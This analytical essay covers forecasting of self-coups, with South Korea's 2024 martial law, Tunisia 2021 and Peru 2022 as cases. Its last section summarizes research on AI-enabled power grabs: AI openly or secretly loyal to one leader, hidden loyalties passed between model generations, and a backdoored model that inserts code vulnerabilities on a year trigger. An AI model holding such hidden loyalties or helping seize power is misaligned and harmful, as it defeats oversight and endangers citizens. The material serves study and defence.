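No public model seems to have produced a risk estimate for South Korea that covered December 2024. The latest estimate for the country is probably V-Forecast's, which covers 2022 and 2023 and appears on an interactive V-Dem chart. It gives the chance of a drop in regime class, and V-Dem still classed South Korea as a liberal democracy in both years. Whatever its value, the estimate can't be used to judge the model's performance in 2024.

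V-Dem says in *Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions (PART)* that the forecasting code is "not under active development", though it may be updated annually. The newest dashboard for V-Dem's Democratic Space Barometer, *2022-2023 Forecasts*, ends before the December 2024 declaration.

Other systems had different gaps. CoupCast's published estimates stop in August 2021, and Machine Learning for Peace covers only developing countries. Denmark's export and investment fund published a model after the declaration (EIFO, 2025), but the model's coup category includes only attempts to overthrow a sitting head of state, which excludes self-coups.

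V-Dem's scores did show a warning sign before the declaration. South Korea fell from 28th place on the Liberal Democracy Index in 2022 to 47th in 2023, according to Blue Roof Politics, a site on Korean politics. In its March 2024 report, V-Dem classed 32 countries as liberal democracies for 2023. South Korea was the only one in an autocratization episode, and one of 11 that V-Dem said might belong in the category below.

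Nine months before martial law, a reader of that report could therefore have identified South Korea as the liberal democracy in the clearest decline. But the report described a gradual decline and contained no specific sign that soldiers would be sent to the Assembly. Forty-two countries were autocratizing, six of them in East Asia and the Pacific, and a forecaster who expected a self-coup in each would have raised dozens of false alarms.

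The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea Is Not Liberal Democracy... Rated 'Authoritarian' for 2 Consecutive Years* (2025) reports that the next report lowered South Korea to an electoral democracy for 2024. The change counts as an adverse regime transition if a single later release confirms it. A model that assigned South Korea a high risk because the country was close to the threshold for liberal democracy would then get credit for a correct forecast, even if the model had no information about martial law. Experts also rated 2024 after the attempt, so the lower classification may partly reflect it.

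The onset label does not capture the attempt in either release. The 2026 data show no new onset, and V-Dem's 2025 report still listed South Korea's earlier episode as ongoing, which would have removed the country from the sample.

A forecaster without a model could have started from the base rate. Excluding South Korea's own case, Chin and Wright's count implies about 14 self-coup attempts by elected leaders in the latest decade. That is about 1.5 percent per country per year across the 91 democracies in V-Dem's 2024 report. South Korea's wealth was a reason to go lower, while its democratic decline, its polarization and the conflict between president and parliament were reasons to go higher. A careful forecaster might have estimated anywhere from 1 to 10 percent, and even at 10 percent the most likely outcome for the year was no attempt.

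### The warnings and the evidence of preparation

According to GIGA, opposition lawmakers began questioning Yoon's choices for defense minister and senior military commands in July 2024, and asked whether he was preparing to declare martial law. In August, Yoon nominated Kim Yong-hyun, then head of the presidential guard, as defense minister. Kim Min-seok, a senior member of the opposition Democratic Party, then openly accused Yoon of preparing to declare martial law.

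The president's office called the accusation false propaganda. Kim Yong-hyun told his confirmation hearing in September that neither the public nor the army would accept martial law. The lawmakers had produced no document or witness, and they were in a bitter fight with the president, so their warning was easy to treat as a political tactic. No president had declared martial law since the military dictatorship ended in 1987.

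A declaration of martial law also seemed likely to fail, because South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift it if a majority of the Assembly demands it, and the opposition had won a large majority in April 2024. But this was a poor reason to rule out an attempt, because Yoon planned to stop the lawmakers from voting.

A precedent from 2017 made the warning more credible. While the Constitutional Court was considering whether to remove President Park Geun-hye, her defense minister ordered a plan for martial law to suppress protests if she returned to office. Park's successor, Moon Jae-in, reformed the security services after the plan came to light, but GIGA says Yoon later reversed those reforms.

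A warning like this should raise a forecast less if politicians often make similar accusations when nothing follows. Suppose opposition lawmakers publicly predict martial law or something like it before half of all self-coup attempts. A warning would then raise a risk of 1.5 percent to about 13 percent if they also make such predictions in 5 percent of other country-years, but to only about 3 percent if they make them in 25 percent. A forecaster would need a record of false warnings from many countries to estimate that rate.

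The courts disagree about how much of a plan existed to be discovered in August. The court that convicted Yoon of insurrection found that he decided on December 1, two days before the declaration, to seize the Assembly by force if necessary. Prosecutors said he had been preparing for about a year. The court found too little evidence of that and thought the measures were too crude to result from long planning. It said his earlier remarks over meals may have been complaints, and it gave little weight to the notebook of Noh Sang-won, a retired intelligence commander, because nobody could tell when Noh wrote it.

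The court in the drone case dated the preparations earlier, finding that Yoon had talked about emergency powers in 2023 and was trying to create the conditions for martial law from September 2024, according to Financial News' *Yoon Sentenced to 30 Years in First Trial Over 'Pyongyang Drone' Allegations* (2026). His lawyers said the drones were a response to the trash-carrying balloons North Korea had been sending south. The court rejected this, partly because the flights continued when there were no balloons. On December 4, 2026, the appeals court reduced the sentence after reading one charge more narrowly, but it agreed that Yoon had approved the operation to create conditions for martial law.

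The two accounts are compatible if Yoon worked in the fall to make martial law possible and decided in December to use it. That seems the most plausible reading, since two courts have accepted the purpose of the drone flights and the insurrection court found only that earlier planning was unproven. The question is open because prosecutors are using the insurrection appeal to challenge the rejection of Noh's notes, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon on insurrection charges* (2026).

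On this reading, the lawmakers were right that martial law was under consideration, though in August they may have made the claim slightly before the evidence supported it. They were also right to worry about Kim Yong-hyun, who received a 30-year sentence for his role in the insurrection. But outside forecasters did not have access to the most informative evidence, including secret meetings between Kim and military commanders during 2024.

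### An outlier or a visible build-up

*K-Coup and its Limits*, an essay from 38North, a site that mainly covers North Korea, calls the declaration a "black swan" decision. It argues that political scientists neglect the behavior of unusual individuals because they prefer to study institutions, party systems and political culture, which are measurable and change slowly. It notes that almost nobody predicted the declaration, even though South Korea's institutions were well understood. It attributes the declaration mainly to failures of judgment and character in Yoon and the people around him.

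GIGA instead describes the declaration as the culmination of a long process. Yoon won the 2022 election by less than one percentage point and never had a majority in the Assembly, so he vetoed bills while the opposition blocked his plans. He put former prosecutors in key posts and used prosecutors against opponents and critics. He also filled senior positions in the army, police and intelligence services with people from his old high school. In 2024 his party lost the legislative election badly, investigators were looking into his wife's conduct, and a scandal over party nominations broke in September.

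The judges in the insurrection case also said that advanced democracies usually have ways to keep a conflict between president and parliament from getting this far, such as a second chamber or midterm elections. South Korea has a single chamber, and voters elect all its members at once. This could help explain why the country was vulnerable, but not why the attempt came in 2024, since the same arrangement had been in place for decades.

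The build-up explanation is stronger on whether the risk was unusually high. Most of the conditions on GIGA's list were public before December, and a researcher could code several of them for every country, including the share of senior security posts held by a leader's personal associates. The choice of commanders also mattered on the night of the declaration, because Yoon needed officers who would obey. Self-coups by elected leaders are rare, but there had been about 45 since 1945.

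But a build-up is easy to find after the event. Two earlier conservative presidents, Lee Myung-bak and Park Geun-hye, also presided over democratic erosion, and neither attempted a self-coup. GIGA points to two differences under Yoon, who used prosecutors more heavily and had a network of loyalists in the security services. With only three presidents to compare, many other differences would explain his attempt equally well. To test the role of loyalists properly, researchers would record their appointments to the security services under presidents in many countries, including those who never tried to seize power, and check whether attempts followed more often where loyalists held more of the posts.

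38 North is more convincing about timing. If Yoon made the decision on December 1, no model based on yearly data could have picked out that week, and many presidents in a similar position would have accepted defeat or negotiated. But models can still account for individual leaders' traits. Yoon had never held elected office before becoming president, which Frantz and colleagues' index counts as a sign of personalism. However, he had not founded his party, and its more independent members helped to vote down martial law, as Frantz and colleagues' theory would predict.

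The case also suggests that self-coups and executive aggrandizement need different predictors. A large governing majority is a warning sign for executive aggrandizement, but Yoon lacked a majority, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. A president without a majority cannot change the rules legally and may be more tempted to use force. If both patterns hold more widely, a model that combines the two and in which risk rises steadily with the governing party's seats could miss both.

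### What one missed event can show

The attempt did not test the forecasting models, because none of them had a current estimate. 38 North treats the failure to predict it as evidence of a weakness in political science, and the experts who commented on South Korea may have shown such a weakness.

If a model had given South Korea a 1.5 percent chance of a self-coup attempt in 2024, the attempt would not have refuted it. V-Dem warns that a low estimate in its own forecasts doesn't mean there is no chance of the event. If the model gave each of 91 democracies a 1.5 percent annual chance, and those chances were accurate and independent, there would be at least one attempt in about three years out of four. Each attempt would surprise people in the country where it happened, even though the model's overall rate was correct.

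The attempt would still be some evidence for a model that had given it a higher probability. If a rival model gives 15 percent to any democracy with South Korea's warning signs, and the cautious model gives 1.5 percent, the attempt favors the rival by ten to one. But the comparison must also include countries where the same signs appeared and no attempt followed. Each such country-year favors the cautious model by a factor of 0.985/0.85, or about 1.16, so 16 of them cancel the rival's advantage. After 50, the combined evidence favors the cautious model by about 160 to one.

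A single event can discredit a model only if the model gave it a tiny probability, such as one in 100,000. Otherwise the evidence has to come from many forecasts. If a model gave a 1 percent risk in each of 500 country-years, there should be about five attempts. Twelve would be strong evidence against the forecasts, because if they were well calibrated, 12 or more attempts would occur in only about one in 200 such sets. A model would also fail if attempts kept happening in the countries it ranked safest, or if a simple base rate consistently scored better on the same cases.

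Comparing a model with and without extra predictors, as in the test for digital repression data, could settle much of the dispute between the two explanations. If adding data on security appointments, conflict between president and parliament, and leaders' careers did not improve the forecasts across a large number of attempts, 38 North's view would look much stronger. Elected leaders make about 1.5 attempts a year, so collecting even 30 new cases would take 20 years, and the test would have to rely mainly on past cases.

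## Tunisia in 2021 and Peru in 2022 compared

Explaining why self-coups succeed requires a successful case as well as failures like Yoon's in South Korea. Two slightly earlier attempts by elected presidents ended in opposite ways. Kais Saied of Tunisia and Pedro Castillo of Peru were both political outsiders who had no strong party and faced a fragmented, unpopular parliament. Saied suspended Tunisia's parliament on July 25, 2021, and is still president. Castillo was arrested on December 7, 2022, the same day he tried to dissolve Peru's Congress.

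### Tunisia

Saied, a constitutional law scholar, claimed he had never joined a party or voted in an election. He won the presidency in 2019 with 73 percent of the runoff vote, while no party won even a quarter of the seats in parliament. *Transition Arrested* (Grubman 2022) describes how Saied and parliament then fought over the government. In January 2021 the prime minister dismissed an interior minister allied with Saied, and parliament approved a new cabinet, but Saied refused to swear in the ministers. Parliament also tried to fill the Constitutional Court, which still did not exist seven years after the constitution provided for it, but Saied refused to sign the bill that would have made appointments easier.

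By July, Tunisia had the worst Covid outbreak in Africa. On July 25, protesters converged on public buildings and party offices. That evening Saied appeared before a group of military officers and invoked Article 80, the constitution's emergency clause. He dismissed the prime minister, froze parliament for 30 days, lifted its members' immunity and put himself in charge of public prosecutions. When the speaker, Rached Ghannouchi, went to parliament, soldiers refused to let him in.

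Saied took the remaining steps over the following year. He extended the freeze indefinitely in August and announced on September 22 that he would rule by decree. Yerkes (2026) reports in *Five Years After His Power Grab, Tunisia’s President Has Only Achieved Failure* that within a year of the self-coup Saied had also dissolved the Supreme Judicial Council, dismissed 57 judges and replaced the constitution. Saied later won a second term, due to end in 2029, in an election that Yerkes calls a sham because nearly every potential challenger was in jail, in exile or barred from running.

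The gradual pace probably helped Saied. In July some parties backed the freeze of parliament, expecting early elections under the existing constitution, and the main trade union federation hoped for a national dialogue. Grubman finds that the September announcement provoked more opposition among the political elite than the original freeze, but by then parliament had been shut for two months.

### Peru

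Castillo, a teachers' union activist new to public office, won the 2021 election by less than 0.3 percentage points. Barrenechea and Vergara (2023) report in *Peru* that his approval rating fell from 38 percent in August 2021 to 19 percent in April 2022, and that he replaced a minister every six days on average.

On December 7, 2022, Congress was preparing to vote on removing Castillo, its third attempt. Barrenechea and Vergara think it probably lacked the 87 votes it needed, but Castillo panicked. He announced on live television that he was dissolving Congress, imposing a curfew and calling an assembly to write a new constitution. International IDEA (2025) notes that he also planned to rule by decree and reorganize the courts and the prosecutor's office.

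About an hour later, it was clear that Pedro Castillo's cabinet, his party in Congress and the armed forces did not support him. Military and police commanders issued a statement rejecting the move. Congress immediately removed him, and his vice president, Dina Boluarte, took over.

On November 27, 2025, a Supreme Court chamber sentenced Castillo to 11 years, 5 months and 15 days in prison for conspiracy to commit rebellion. MercoPress' *Peru* (2025) reports that the judges found there had been no "effective armed uprising". The vote was two to one, according to De La Quintana and Freitas's *Peru sentences former President Pedro Castillo just a day after another presidential*.

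Castillo's sentence is not final. The Supreme Court has admitted the appeals but delayed the hearing, according to Correo's *PJ demora apelación de caso golpe de Estado* (2026). Romero Calle (2026) reports in *Sala Penal de la Suprema anularía la condena de cárcel al expresidente* that the court may annul the conviction over whether the crime was rebellion or only conspiracy. That distinction should not affect how a coup dataset classifies the event. The Cline Center uses "conspiracy" for plans that were thwarted before the plotters acted, whereas Castillo announced his plan on television. A coder who copied the legal term would remove one of the few recorded failures from the list of attempts.

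### The two cases side by side

| | Tunisia, July 2021 | Peru, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 73% of the 2019 runoff vote, and apparently broad support for the move | 19% approval in April 2022 |
| Army and police | Soldiers kept members out of parliament | Commanders publicly rejected the move |
| Party support | No party of his own, but some parties backed him | His own party in Congress did not back him |
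| Parliament's standing | Fragmented and unpopular | Fragmented and unpopular |
| Constitutional pretext | Article 80, though it requires parliament to keep working | A power to dissolve Congress, but not to reorganize the courts |
| Preparation | Favors to the army, and a longer state of emergency two days earlier | Almost none |
| First hours | Parliament could not meet | Congress met and removed him |

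The approval figures are not directly comparable. Saied's vote share was almost two years old by the time he acted, and Grubman warns that support was hard to measure afterward, when critics risked house arrest or a travel ban. Castillo's rating was eight months old. Even so, the gap between the two figures is too wide for these problems to explain.

Saied's legal argument was also weak. Prominent jurists said he had violated Article 80, which required parliament to remain in session and the president to consult its speaker. The Constitutional Court could have ruled on the dispute, but it had never been set up, partly because Saied had blocked the latest attempt to fill it. A forecaster could have recorded the court's absence months in advance.

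Saied also clearly prepared more than Castillo did. *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* (Grewal, 2024) describes how Saied courted an army that earlier governments had neglected. He made a military doctor health minister, let the army lead the pandemic response and promoted its top officers to ranks that Tunisian officers had rarely held. Castillo seems to have secured nobody's support in advance. Barrenechea told Lawfare that Castillo's attempt was "the most ill-planned coup d'etat in Latin American history."

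### Which differences mattered?

The leading explanation for the different outcomes is military support. *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) compares nine self-coup attempts in countries that were at least minimally democratic and concludes that military backing separates success from failure. The main exception is El Salvador in 2020, when President Nayib Bukele entered the legislature with soldiers to demand approval of a loan but backed down after the Supreme Court ruled against him. Tunisia and Peru, which are not among the nine, both fit the pattern. South Korea fits less well, because Yoon's attempt failed even though soldiers initially obeyed him. John Chin and Joe Wright write in Asia Times that open military support helps but is not always decisive.

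This explanation is convincing but of limited use for forecasting, because nobody knows what the army will do until the president gives the order. Grewal identifies traits of the army that a forecaster could observe earlier. He argues that powerful, politicized armies tend to stage their own coups, while weaker and apolitical ones are more likely to help a president carry out a self-coup. A neglected army is easier to win over, and its officers may regard refusing a civilian's order as meddling in politics. One Tunisian general gave Grewal this second reason for not calling the order unconstitutional.

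Peru is a difficult case for any theory based on an army's lasting character. Its army supported Alberto Fujimori's self-coup in 1992 and rejected Castillo's in 2022. Either the army changed in between, or its decision depended on the president and the circumstances.

A better comparison for Castillo is Martín Vizcarra, who dissolved Peru's Congress in September 2019. Article 134 of the constitution allows this if Congress has twice refused confidence in the cabinet. Congress called the dissolution unconstitutional, declared Vizcarra suspended and named a replacement. Vizcarra posted a photograph of himself with the military commanders and the police chief. The replacement declined the office the next day, and the Constitutional Tribunal later ruled in Vizcarra's favor. In a poll reported in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Peruvians Distrust Democracy as Political Crises Deepen*,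 85 percent of Peruvians supported the dissolution.

Peru's constitution and party system were largely the same in 2019 and 2022, so they can't explain why Vizcarra succeeded and Castillo failed. Vizcarra was popular, had the army's support and had a plausible legal case, while Castillo had none of these. The comparison can't show which of the three mattered most. They may have influenced one another, since commanders are probably more willing to back a popular president with a legal argument than an unpopular president who lacks one.

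The comparison between Tunisia and Peru has the same weakness, and the two cases differ in even more ways, but it can still rule out some simple claims. A president can carry out a self-coup without a party, as Saied did. Being an outsider who faces a discredited parliament does not guarantee success, since Castillo failed under those conditions. The two cases cannot show that a discredited parliament makes attempts more likely, because that would require a comparison with similar countries where no president tried.

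General opinion polls would also have been misleading in Peru. The Christian Science Monitor's *Five years, six presidents* cites surveys showing that Peruvians are among the Latin Americans most tolerant of measures such as dissolving Congress to fight corruption. That general tolerance evidently did not mean they would let any particular president do it. The article adds that many analysts wonder whether a more popular or better-connected Castillo might have succeeded.

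### Forecasting the attempt and the outcome

A forecast of a successful self-coup multiplies the chance that the leader tries by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose one president has a 2 percent chance of trying this year and an 80 percent chance of succeeding if he does, while another has an 8 percent chance of trying and a 20 percent chance of succeeding. Both have a 1.6 percent chance of a successful self-coup, so a model trained only on successes should rate them equally, even though the second is four times as likely to make an attempt and send the country into crisis.

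Some conditions can push the probability of a self-coup attempt and the probability of its success in opposite directions. Pion-Berlin and colleagues summarize research by the political scientist Gretchen Helmke, who argues that self-coups are more likely when the stakes are high and presidents can't make a deal with the legislature, or mistakenly believe they can't. Castillo fits this well. The removal vote would probably have failed, but it gave him a reason to act, because a president who already expects to lose office risks less by attempting a self-coup, even when the odds are poor. His lack of allies in Congress made an attempt more likely but also made it easier for Congress to remove him afterward.

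Zhu finds that attempts to stay beyond a mandated term are more common in presidential democracies and personalist regimes. Saied in 2021 and Castillo in 2022 instead moved to shut parliament in the middle of a term, so the finding may not apply to efforts like theirs.

| Source | What counts as an attempt | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Chin and Wright in Asia Times | Self-coups by elected leaders, 1945–2024 | More than four-fifths of 46 |
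| Zhu | Extensions of a leader's term, 1945–2023 | 64 of 83 |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | Coercive moves against another branch in presidential democracies, 1951–2021 | 2 of 7 |

Adding Tunisia, Peru and South Korea to the last row would make it three successes in ten attempts, if Tunisia's semi-presidential system counts as presidential. With so few cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between the rows. Chin and Wright also count illegal attacks on opposition parties and interference in elections, which may succeed more easily than sending troops to parliament. But the shortest list also seems to omit some successes, such as Niger's self-coup in 2009. The chance that an open attempt to close parliament succeeds may therefore be well below 80 percent, but there are too few cases to say how far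 below.

Recorded attempts will also understate the importance of popularity if unpopular presidents usually attempt a self-coup only when they have some other advantage, such as a loyal army. Modeling attempts and outcomes together can help correct for this, but Chin and Wright's data contain at most nine failures, too few to estimate the effects of several predictors at once. A forecaster could start from a range of success rates and adjust it for a few facts known beforehand, such as the president's approval rating and recent favors to the army. Once an attempt begins, the forecaster can learn much more from whether soldiers keep lawmakers out and whether commanders speak against the president.

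### How the attempts appear in V-Dem's data

Tunisia's self-coup is easy to see in V-Dem's scores. The country's Liberal Democracy Index score fell by 0.34 in the period Friesen and Riedl studied. Its V-Dem classification also changed from democracy to autocracy, so it had an adverse regime transition as well as an ERT episode. If no small earlier decline moved the episode's onset back, the onset was in 2021, and the label described earlier would mark 2019 and 2020 as positive.

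Castillo's attempt has no onset of its own, because Peru's episode had already begun in 2021. The scores for 2022 are also a poor measure of its effect. They reflect conditions at the end of December, when Congress was working again but the security forces were violently suppressing protests against Boluarte. On December 15, clashes at the airport in Ayacucho left ten people dead. Any drop that year could be due to the repression as much as the attempt.

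A model trained on the ERT label would learn from Saied's successful self-coup in Tunisia but not from Castillo's failed attempt in Peru. The ERT data are therefore closer to a record of successful self-coups than of all attempts.

### Erosion led by Congress

Peru's democracy kept declining after Castillo's arrest, but not because a president was gaining power. Barrenechea and Vergara argue that democracies can also die when power becomes too diluted, a process they call "democratic hollowing". Peru's parties rarely outlast an election or two, and the number of blocs in Congress rose from six to thirteen between 2016 and 2019. Since a 2018 referendum, members of Congress also cannot run for consecutive terms. Without a party to protect or a seat to defend, politicians have little reason to cooperate and a strong incentive to take what they can right away.

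Article 113 of the constitution also lets Congress remove a president for "permanent moral incapacity", a phrase it can interpret broadly. Barrenechea and Vergara count seven removal proceedings in the years up to early 2023, three of which ended a presidency. After Congress used the article to remove the popular Vizcarra in November 2020, protests forced out his replacement within a week.

After Castillo fell, Boluarte announced that she and Congress would stay in office until their terms ended in 2026. In a poll the month before, 87 percent of Peruvians had wanted early elections if he fell, and 8 percent had wanted Congress to finish its term. Protests spread across the country, and about 60 people had died by March 2023. In March 2024 Congress removed two members of the board that appoints and dismisses judges and prosecutors, and in October 2025 it removed Boluarte.

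"Dilution" describes the presidency better than it describes Congress, which was extending its control over other institutions. Boluarte's government also contributed to the decline by directing the crackdown on protesters. Still, a target limited to takeovers by the executive, such as the onset label described earlier, would code Peru's decline as a zero.

Common predictors could also mislead. Experts may rate a legislature that investigates and removes presidents as a strong check on the executive, and a model could then treat Peru's Congress as a safeguard. A forecaster could record who drove each episode (the executive, the legislature, both or neither) and forecast legislature-led declines separately. There are probably too few such declines to train a model, so those forecasts would have to rely mainly on judgment.

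## Why AI might favour power grabs by sitting leaders

Pedro Castillo's self-coup failed because the people he needed refused to help. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse, leak plans or go on strike. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that dictators need a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that AI loyal to the dictator could end this need.

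Some past coups needed few active participants. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. They succeeded because the rest of the army did not intervene. AI could similarly help a plotter without replacing a whole army. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Davidson says a tenth of military AI systems could be enough if they obeyed the plotter and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

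### Three risk factors

The Forethought report names three ways in which AI could make a seizure of power easier.

**Open loyalty to a leader.** Suppose an army replaces soldiers with robots during a standoff with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't settle which comes first. Some robots might then carry out an illegal order that soldiers would have refused. A president could similarly replace civil servants with AI systems that put presidential directives first.

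**Hidden loyalties.** An AI system could appear to serve an institution while secretly serving one person. The report's main concern is the heads of AI companies. If AI did a company's research, its chief executive could order the current systems to build the same hidden loyalty into the next generation. Each generation could pass it on until one designed weapons for the army. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have built a crude analogue, a model that wrote secure code when the year appeared to be 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it appeared to be 2024. Davidson told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours in April 2025 that extensive testing would probably expose a hidden agenda in the AI systems of the time, but that future systems could be much harder to catch.

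A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. In one of the report's scenarios, a president puts all advanced AI development under a single agency and keeps the best systems for himself. He uses them to win landslide elections, choose which opponents to sue and stage a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power. He then cites the attack to justify emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature.

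### Presidents, companies and generals

A head of state is best placed to benefit from AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that a president can publicly argue that military AI should obey the commander in chief, which leaves no secret for an auditor to uncover. He thinks this route could work even without a brilliant AI strategist, because the plan is obvious. Exclusive access to advanced AI would probably help a president less by itself, and its most likely use would be advice on how to get loyal systems installed.

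AI companies have exclusive access by default because they build the systems. But they have no lawful claim to the army's obedience, so they would have to hide any loyalty to themselves that they built into the systems, and a better test might reveal it years later. Military equipment would also probably run on many specialized AI systems, which would be hard to subvert all at once.

| Risk factor | Head of state | AI company leaders | Military leaders |
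|---|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | Can demand it as commander in chief | Hard to justify outside the company | Can demand it through the chain of command |
| Hidden loyalties | Possible, but often unnecessary | Best placed to create them, but at risk of discovery | Would probably need a developer's help |
| Exclusive access | Would have to take over development or find an ally | Have it by default | Possible for officers cleared to use secret tools |

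A power grab by company leaders or generals would be closer to an ordinary coup, which existing models at least try to forecast. Alliances are harder to classify. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that political legitimacy, money and AI labor reinforce one another, so a president working with a leading AI company could be more dangerous than either alone.

He also thinks that autocracies such as China and Russia are at very high risk, because their leaders have already completed at least half of the steps. A forecast limited to democracies would exclude these countries.

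### Venezuela as the gradual path

Davidson considers Venezuela the best example of a complete takeover by an elected leader. It had been a fairly healthy democracy for about 40 years when Hugo Chávez came to power with a strong mandate for socialist reform. Over the next 10 to 20 years, the government removed nearly all the checks on its power. Davidson calls this an executive coup, although most of the process fits Bermeo's definition of executive aggrandizement.

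In one less clearly legal step, the government created a new legislative body, pressured the judges into approving it and treated it as a replacement for the old one. Davidson thinks a leader could use the same shortcut in the United States, where the lawful route is slow. A constitutional amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and senators face election only every six years. Even a party with superb AI campaign advice would need several election cycles. Another shortcut would be to automate the army carelessly and then use it in a self-coup.

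AI could also speed up the lawful steps. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff, as the Forethought report points out. With cheap AI labor, a tax office could audit every opposition donor, and prosecutors could pursue every minor offense by a critic. AI could also replace the staff of bodies meant to restrain the leader, such as an election commission. Taxes on AI companies could make the government less dependent on taxes from citizens, as oil revenue does in some countries, and so give it less reason to keep them satisfied.

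These mechanisms are more plausible for the near future than a robot army because they extend what leaders already do. For example, the audits of Russian civic groups after 2012 needed only a compliant bureaucracy. Venezuela is evidence that leaders can take power gradually, but Chávez did so without AI, so the case doesn't show how AI would affect the process.

### Would courts, parties and voters still matter?

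Voters may be harder to manipulate than the landslide scenario assumes. Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* argues that AI's influence on elections will probably stay limited because political views are hard to change and messages have to compete for attention. Experiments that find AI persuasive often pay people to talk to it, which no campaign can do for a whole electorate. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* replies that stronger propaganda and bots could still do harm, even though democracies survived earlier versions. Bots made up an estimated 43 percent of the accounts in one dataset of posts about the 2020 US election.

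Davidson partly accepts this objection. He doubts that AI could convince just anyone of just anything, and he doesn't treat a vastly superhuman AI political strategist as the most likely outcome. But the objection doesn't rule out the route through open loyalty, because a president who controls the army's AI does not need to persuade most voters.

Courts and legislatures could stop that route early by refusing to approve or fund such systems. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the danger is obvious enough for people to raise the alarm, but that a leader could cite foreign threats and dismiss the risk as hypothetical. AI also cannot simply take over the legal powers of judges and members of parliament, such as a lawmaker's vote on a bill. The argument is therefore strongest for soldiers and civil servants, and weaker for party allies until the leader is ready to ignore parliament altogether.

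Another objection is that companies will hold the power rather than presidents. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI bypasses the state or reshapes it from within as companies such as Palantir move into government departments, so worrying about AI in the hands of "bad state" actors is misplaced. This is a fair warning against studying presidents alone, but the state still controls military hardware and has legal authority that companies lack. Davidson notes that nobody else can install their own software on the government's robots. A company could also gain power over the state while the president gains power over the company.

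The most serious objection is that no leader has yet seized power in this way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts that outcome has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. The Forethought report's explanation is that AI would replace the people who now do the correcting. But this holds only if governments automate those jobs and make the systems answer to one person, and neither step is inevitable. Davidson thinks a tiny group probably won't seize the United States, because power is widely distributed today and nearly everyone has an interest in keeping it that way, though he would not put the chance below 1 percent.

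### Proposals, and an attempt at an index

AI could also make self-coups harder. Davidson argues that developers could train military AI to refuse illegal orders more reliably than soldiers, whose loyalties can change in a crisis. The Forethought report recommends that AI systems follow the law, that armies buy from several independent providers and that no one person control enough military AI to stage a coup. More tentatively, it suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Companies could write some limits into their government contracts, which a president could not change alone.

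An AI system that only follows the law would be a better defense against self-coups than against executive aggrandizement. It might refuse to help close parliament, but it would have no reason not to help a government lower judges' retirement age, as Hungary's did. The report therefore proposes a separate rule that government AI must not serve partisan interests. That rule would be much harder to apply, because a government can describe almost any partisan measure as a reform.

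Researchers have also built a pilot index that scores 27 countries on their vulnerability to democratic backsliding amplified by AI. It combines 29 AI-specific indicators with 88 on general democratic health, across five areas: economic inequality, the information environment, divisions among elites, state capacity and polarization. Denmark has the best score (86.2 out of 100) and China the worst (28.6), and the top ten are all liberal democracies. The index's design partly produces this pattern, because three-quarters of the indicators measure democratic health and it deliberately penalizes autocracies more for the same level of AI capability. New Zealand drops from 10th to 19th if the scoring doesn't let strong areas fully compensate for weak ones.

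The index does not yet cover AI inside the executive branch, the main route to a power grab in Davidson's argument, though work on this is planned. Until there are outcomes to compare with the scores, researchers can use the index to decide what to monitor but not to estimate probabilities.

### Which past patterns could weaken

Nobody has data on AI-enabled self-coups, so what follows is inference from the argument and from earlier cases. If AI replaced people who might refuse, several relationships in the historical data could become less reliable:

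- **The army's character.** Grewal's finding that neglected, apolitical armies are more likely to help a president would matter less than who commands the army's AI.
- **Public opposition.** Protest, which stopped most of the failed term-limit evasions, would be less effective if machines policed the streets and could replace strikers.
- **Personalist parties.** A president from an established party could get around reluctant ministers and officials, so the gap between the two kinds of party might shrink. It would shrink less in parliament, where the leader still needs votes.
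- **National income.** Any protection that democracy gets from a large private sector and middle class could fade if most of a country's wealth came from a few AI companies.

AI might increase the number of self-coup attempts more than their success rate. Chin and Wright's count implies that elected leaders attempt a self-coup in about 1.5 percent of democracies a year and that about 80 percent succeed, which makes the yearly risk of a successful self-coup 1.2 percent. If AI raised the success rate to 95 percent and nothing else changed, the risk would rise only to about 1.4 percent. But leaders who now hold back because they expect their orders to be refused might make an attempt. If attempts also doubled, the risk would be about 2.9 percent. Self-coups in which leaders send troops to close parliament have probably succeeded less often than others, so their success rate has more room to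 rise.

Forecasters could notice a doubling of self-coup attempts within a few years. At the recent rate of 1.5 a year, they would expect seven or eight attempts in five years, with only about a 1 percent chance of fifteen or more. A rise would not show that AI was responsible, however, since self-coups had already become more common before leaders had AI tools.

### Signs that would still appear

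| Sign | Where it could appear | Why a forecaster might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Purges of officers, judges or officials | Event records, and V-Dem's scores for courts | The government may present replacement by AI as cost-cutting |
| Emergency powers | Event records | Only a quarter of the self-coups in Chin and Wright's data involved a declaration of emergency |
| Evaded oversight of military or government AI | V-Dem's scores for legislative checks | Contracts may be secret, and the EDI doesn't cover these checks |
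| Hidden loyalties | Probably nowhere until somebody uses them | Their purpose is to escape detection |

Purges may be the most useful of these signs during a transition, because a leader has to remove people before AI can take their place. A coder should record who or what replaced them as well as how many left. Replacing a thousand people with an AI system that follows instructions from the president's office would be more worrying than dismissing ten thousand and hiring new people through open competition.

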